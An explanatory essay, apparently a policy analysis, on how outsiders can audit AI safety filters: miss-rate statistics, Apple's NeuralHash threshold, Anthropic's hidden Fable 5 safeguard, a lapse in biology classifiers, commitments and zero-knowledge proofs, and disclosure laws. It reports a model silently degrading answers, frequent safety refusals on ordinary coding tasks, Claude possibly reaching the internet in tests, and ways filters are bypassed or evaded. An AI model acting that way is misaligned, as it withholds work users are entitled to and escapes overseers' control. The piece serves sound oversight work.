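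A wider safety margin reduces both gaming and accumulated risk. Cutting the highest permitted risk per answer from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the chance of harm over 1,000 answers at the limit from 63% to just under 10%. But growth in use can undo this, since 10,000 answers at the new limit bring the chance back to 63%. A service that grew tenfold every year would need a cutoff ten times stricter every year to keep the total risk steady, and each cut would block requests more likely to be harmless than those blocked by the one before. A good fallback or an access tier would reduce the burden of those refusals.

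## What a published cutoff gives an auditor

An auditor who learns that a filter withholds answers scoring above 0.8 still can't see the scores, and neither can an attacker. The auditor needs far more information, though, because an audit has to measure how often harmful requests get answers and how often harmless ones don't, while an attacker may need only one useful answer.

A developer can publish the list of uses it blocks, the cutoff, the filter's measured error rates, or the harm estimator together with its test requests. With only the list, outsiders can send permitted requests and count how many the system blocks. This is fairly easy with Fable 5, because the app notifies users when the model falls back and Anthropic's API returns a category for each refusal. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, 20.9% of the trials hit a safety refusal. Anyone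 with an account and enough money could repeat that test. Some of the refusals may have been intended, so the figure is not an error rate.

Outsiders find it harder to check whether the filter stops prohibited uses. Someone who tests it with requests for malware or dangerous pathogens may break the developer's terms and lose their account, so such tests usually require the developer's permission.

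Written rules also let outsiders check a company's conduct without access to the model. In its scaling policy, Anthropic promises that when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it will publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* uses only the policy and the public record to argue that the company broke this promise.

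### A cutoff without calibration data

Suppose two developers each announce that they withhold any answer with more than a 1% probability of causing harm. One has a calibrated estimator. The other's estimator underestimates every probability tenfold, so that developer releases answers with up to a 10% probability of harm. Both have described their cutoff truthfully. An outsider who sees only answers and refusals can't tell the two apart, since a filter may block less because its users ask safer questions.

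To tell a calibrated estimator from one that understates risk, an auditor needs a set of scored answers and a record of which ones led to harm. Among 1,000 answers scored at a 1% risk of harm, about 10 should turn out harmful if the estimator is calibrated and about 100 if it understates the risk tenfold, a difference that is easy to see. For answers scored at one in a million, the auditor would need about a million known outcomes to expect one harmful case from the calibrated estimator and ten from the other.

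Probably nobody has traced a million answers to their consequences. Auditors can instead check the scores against experts' labels, but those labels record policy violations rather than harm.

An auditor who can also read the filter's logs can search for answers that scored above the published cutoff but were still released, to check whether the system applied the cutoff. A dated record of past cutoffs would also show when a developer loosened the filter, if the estimator hadn't changed.

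### How many tests an error rate needs

Measured error rates are more useful to outsiders than the cutoff because they mean the same thing whatever scale the classifier uses. They are stronger evidence when they come from more tests.

Let m be the filter's miss rate, the share of harmful requests that it lets through. The chance that it catches all of n independent harmful test requests is (1 − m)^n. An auditor who wants 95% confidence solves for the m at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time, so that (1 − m)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small m the solution is m ≈ 3/n.

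| Harmful test requests, with no misses | Miss rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

At a hypothetical price of $20 per expert-written request, 3,000 requests would cost $60,000 and three million would cost $60 million. An auditor who found one miss in 3,000 requests could still say that the miss rate was below about 0.16%, and one who found five could say it was below about 0.35%.

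The requests also have to be independent. Suppose a developer writes 30 harmful requests and rewords each one 100 times. If the filter treats all the wordings of a request alike, the developer has in effect run 30 tests, and a perfect record shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%. A reader who sees "no misses in 3,000 tests" can't detect the repetition without knowing how the developer wrote the requests.

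Even a test with 3,000 independent requests gives a miss rate only for similar requests. Attackers look for the requests a filter handles worst, so developers also pay people to search for weaknesses. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which cover chemical and biological weapons, describes automated evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It is reassuring if the testers find no weaknesses, but an auditor can't convert that result into a miss rate, because nobody knows how the testers' skill compares with a real attacker's.

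An auditor who has the estimator and the developer's test requests can rerun the tests and look for bad labels or near-duplicates. The auditor would still want their own secret requests, in case the developer trained the filter on the published ones. But releasing the estimator to everyone would let attackers see the scores, which is the strongest reason to give it only to chosen auditors.

### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

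Apple published a numeric threshold in 2021. That August it announced a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse among photos that US customers uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. The customer's device would turn each photo into a short code called a NeuralHash, which stays the same if someone resizes or lightly edits the photo. The device would then compare that code with the codes for known abuse images. Apple could examine the matching photos only after the number of matches in an account reached the threshold, and staff would look at them before reporting anyone.

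Apple initially gave no figure, but within days it said the threshold would be 30 and explained why. It wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion. Its tests had found three false matches in 100 million photos, but to be safe it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million.

Outsiders could check that reasoning. Suppose a hypothetical library holds 100,000 photos and false matches are independent. At one false match per million photos, the library would average 0.1 false matches, and the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 would be far below one in a trillion. At one per 10,000, it would average 10, and the chance would be about one in four million, so the threshold would wrongly flag about 100 of 400 million such accounts. False matches in real libraries also aren't independent, because people take many near-identical pictures of the same scene.

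Apple had measured the error rate itself, but critics could test part of the system. Later in August, programmers extracted a version of NeuralHash that was already on Apple's devices. Within hours, others had made two different images with the same code. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second check on its servers, using a different method, would catch such images. Apple kept that method secret, so nobody outside the company could test the claim. Critics also couldn't inspect the database, because Apple had encrypted the codes and possessing the original images is a crime.

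Many critics worried less about false matches than about what else the database might contain, since a government could demand that Apple add political images. A threshold of 30 offers no protection against a changed database. To partly address this, Apple planned to include only codes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions, and to publish a digital fingerprint of the database so that people could check that their device held the same one as everyone else's. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it.

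### The safeguard that Fable 5 users could not see

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that gave outsiders almost nothing to test. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the system card's original wording. It described limits on help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train a large model. The card said these limits would "not be visible to the user"; Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well.

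According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could apply the safeguard by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or giving the model a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check that estimate, because they couldn't tell when the safeguard had acted. The research firm SemiAnalysis said Anthropic's filters were already affecting the firm's work on computer chips, according to Futurism, but it had no way to prove that a particular poor answer came from the safeguard. Likewise, if Fable 5 did badly on a test of AI research, the researchers testing it couldn't know whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard was hiding it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert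 called a model that silently becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI.

Late the next evening, Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible but kept it in place. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, and programmers would receive a reason for each refusal. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that the company apologised and said it had "made the wrong trade-off". Users can now count how often the safeguard acts on their own requests and compare that with Anthropic's estimate.

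Anthropic disclosed the restriction on page 13 of a system card more than 300 pages long, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says the company had not disclosed it in its documentation. Without that disclosure, users might have taken months to notice the restriction, if they noticed at all. Publishing it let people object even though they couldn't measure its effects.

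Anthropic then rewrote the passage. A changelog dated 11 June records that the company had replaced the safeguard, and a later section on the model's welfare still mentions that the first version modified Claude's capabilities as it ran. Anyone who wants the original promise must rely on copies that people like Willison kept. An auditor who compares a rule with a company's behaviour needs the version in force at the time, so developers should archive every version.

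### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Even a rule that stays the same may not apply to every user. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report disclosing that from May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

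The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the traffic would not have appeared in the classifiers' records. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors lacked screening that could have stopped even a person with basic technical training who wanted to build a known weapon. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

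Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. This suggests that few people misused the access, although that conclusion depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous biology.

A published cutoff would not have revealed the gap. If Anthropic had announced a cutoff of 0.8 in 2025 and applied it exactly to the public, outside testers with ordinary accounts would have found the classifiers working as described. Anthropic issued another risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. That report examined how easily attackers could obtain universal jailbreaks, but the contractors didn't need a jailbreak because the classifiers weren't running for them.

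An auditor could have found the gap by comparing the number of answers the models produced with the number of decisions the classifiers logged. If every answer is supposed to pass through a classifier, the two numbers should match. The auditor would have needed usage records from outside the safety system, such as billing or computing-time records, because the flag had removed the safety system's own records.

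thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives Anthropic credit for disclosing failures that it could have kept quiet, but worries about how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. He thinks that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may well have avoided them altogether. He also notes that the August report changed a February risk rating from "very low" to "low". Readers in February had no means of making that correction themselves.

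### Auditors with confidential access

A developer can show an auditor information it keeps from the public. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed passages that would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, saw all the removed text and commented on whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Anthropic used almost the same rule in a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, but promised the removed text only to "some external reviewers".

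Either ground for secrecy could arguably apply to a cutoff. The risk of misuse is a weak reason to withhold the number alone, since an attacker who can't see scores gains little from it, but a stronger reason to withhold the classifier's weights. An auditor who had seen both the cutoff and the weights could say publicly whether secrecy was justified for each.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows how this kind of access works. METR read a version of the February risk report with five passages that are missing from the public one, along with a draft of an internal review. It also sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions and received answers. In the review, METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence, so readers know where they have to trust METR.

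When an auditor's access is confidential, the public gets the auditor's informed opinion but can't check the evidence. Readers have to trust the auditor's skill and independence, and trust the developer to hand over everything relevant. The developer also can't disclose gaps it doesn't know about.

Preparing for an audit can uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company found transcripts that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

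However, someone has to ask for the audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a longer period and can inspect live traffic and ask engineers about unexpected settings, instead of relying on documents the company selects. Such an evaluator would have had a better chance of finding the contractor flag than someone who read the February report. But embedded evaluators can also become friendly with the people they inspect, and the company may still limit which systems they see.

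Anthropic has an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture for this kind of work. Accenture also has a large business helping companies adopt Claude, so the public has to trust that a firm with money at stake will report bad news. A contract could reduce that concern by giving the evaluators a right to publish and preventing Anthropic from ending the arrangement over a finding.

### Commitments, proofs and delayed release

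Cryptography can replace some of this trust. One method is a commitment, which lets a developer record a cutoff secretly and later prove that the record wasn't altered. The developer writes down the cutoff, the classifier's version and a long random string, and runs them through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint on the day the filter goes live. Months later it reveals the original text, and anyone can rerun the calculation to check whether the fingerprints match.

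The random string is essential. Without it, anyone could try every possible cutoff and see which one gave the published fingerprint.

A matching fingerprint proves that the developer wrote down this cutoff before the stated date and hasn't changed the record since. To accept this, an auditor has to trust the hash function and the public record of the date, but not the developer's memory or honesty. The commitment doesn't prove that the filter used the cutoff. A dishonest developer could also publish ten commitments with different cutoffs and later reveal only the most flattering one. Requiring developers to make only one commitment per classifier version and list it in a public register would prevent that.

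Auditors can use commitments too. An auditor could publish the fingerprint of a secret set of test requests, wait for the developer to finish training its classifier, then run the test and reveal the requests. Anyone could confirm that the auditor hadn't chosen the requests after seeing how the classifier behaved.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer would first commit to the classifier's weights and to the cutoff. It would then send a proof with each answer that the committed classifier had scored the answer below the committed cutoff. The user's software could verify the proof without learning the score, the cutoff or the weights.

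These proofs take a lot of computation. "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" (2024) reports proving a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Proving a run of a small classifier would be much faster, but a chat service would still struggle to prove every answer as it went out. It could instead prove a random sample that an auditor picked afterwards. Linear probes are harder, because a complete proof would also have to cover the much larger model whose activations they read. Without that coverage, the user has to trust the developer to have supplied the right activations.

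With a zero-knowledge proof, the user no longer has to trust the developer about which classifier ran or whether it applied the cutoff. The user still has to trust that the classifier works well, because a valid proof can show that a useless filter ran correctly. Proofs also cover only the answers they accompany. The contractors' exchanges would have had no proofs, and someone would have noticed only by checking for missing ones.

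Delayed release is simpler. After replacing a classifier and its cutoff, the developer publishes the old cutoff, the test results and perhaps the old classifier itself. Outsiders can then study past decisions, while attackers get information that is partly out of date. Fable 5's successor arrived after about three months, so the wait need not be long. However, a new classifier may share weaknesses with the old one, which is a reason to release weights later than test results, or never. Without an earlier commitment, the public also has to trust that the published cutoff is the one the developer used.

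### What the law makes developers publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, before they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The framework has to describe how the developer applies safeguards, but it doesn't have to give the score at which a classifier withholds an answer. A developer can satisfy this part of the law by saying that it filters requests about biological weapons and explaining how it judges whether the filter is adequate.

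The law also allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that had included its cutoff could probably remove it on one of these grounds. It would then have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But a developer that never put the cutoff in the document has nothing to redact, so it doesn't have to give the public an explanation, and this clause doesn't require it to keep a record of the number.

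SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that knowingly published one cutoff and used a looser one could violate this rule, while one that published an accurate cutoff but forgot about a flag that bypassed it might have a defence.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar publication duties on developers and also lets them withhold trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety. It doesn't specifically require them to publish a classifier's cutoff either.

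The EU's Code of Practice gives regulators more information than it gives the public. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, including its safeguards. They publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out details if publishing them would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, which could easily cover a cutoff. The Code doesn't specifically require the cutoff even in the full report, but the AI Act lets the AI Office request more information and run its own evaluation of a model.

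Legislators could close this gap without making every cutoff public. They could require developers to file the cutoff and the classifier version with a regulator whenever either changes, and to publish both error rates, along with the number of test requests and who wrote them. They could also require a yearly count of answers that bypassed the classifiers, so that developers would have to look for unfiltered traffic.
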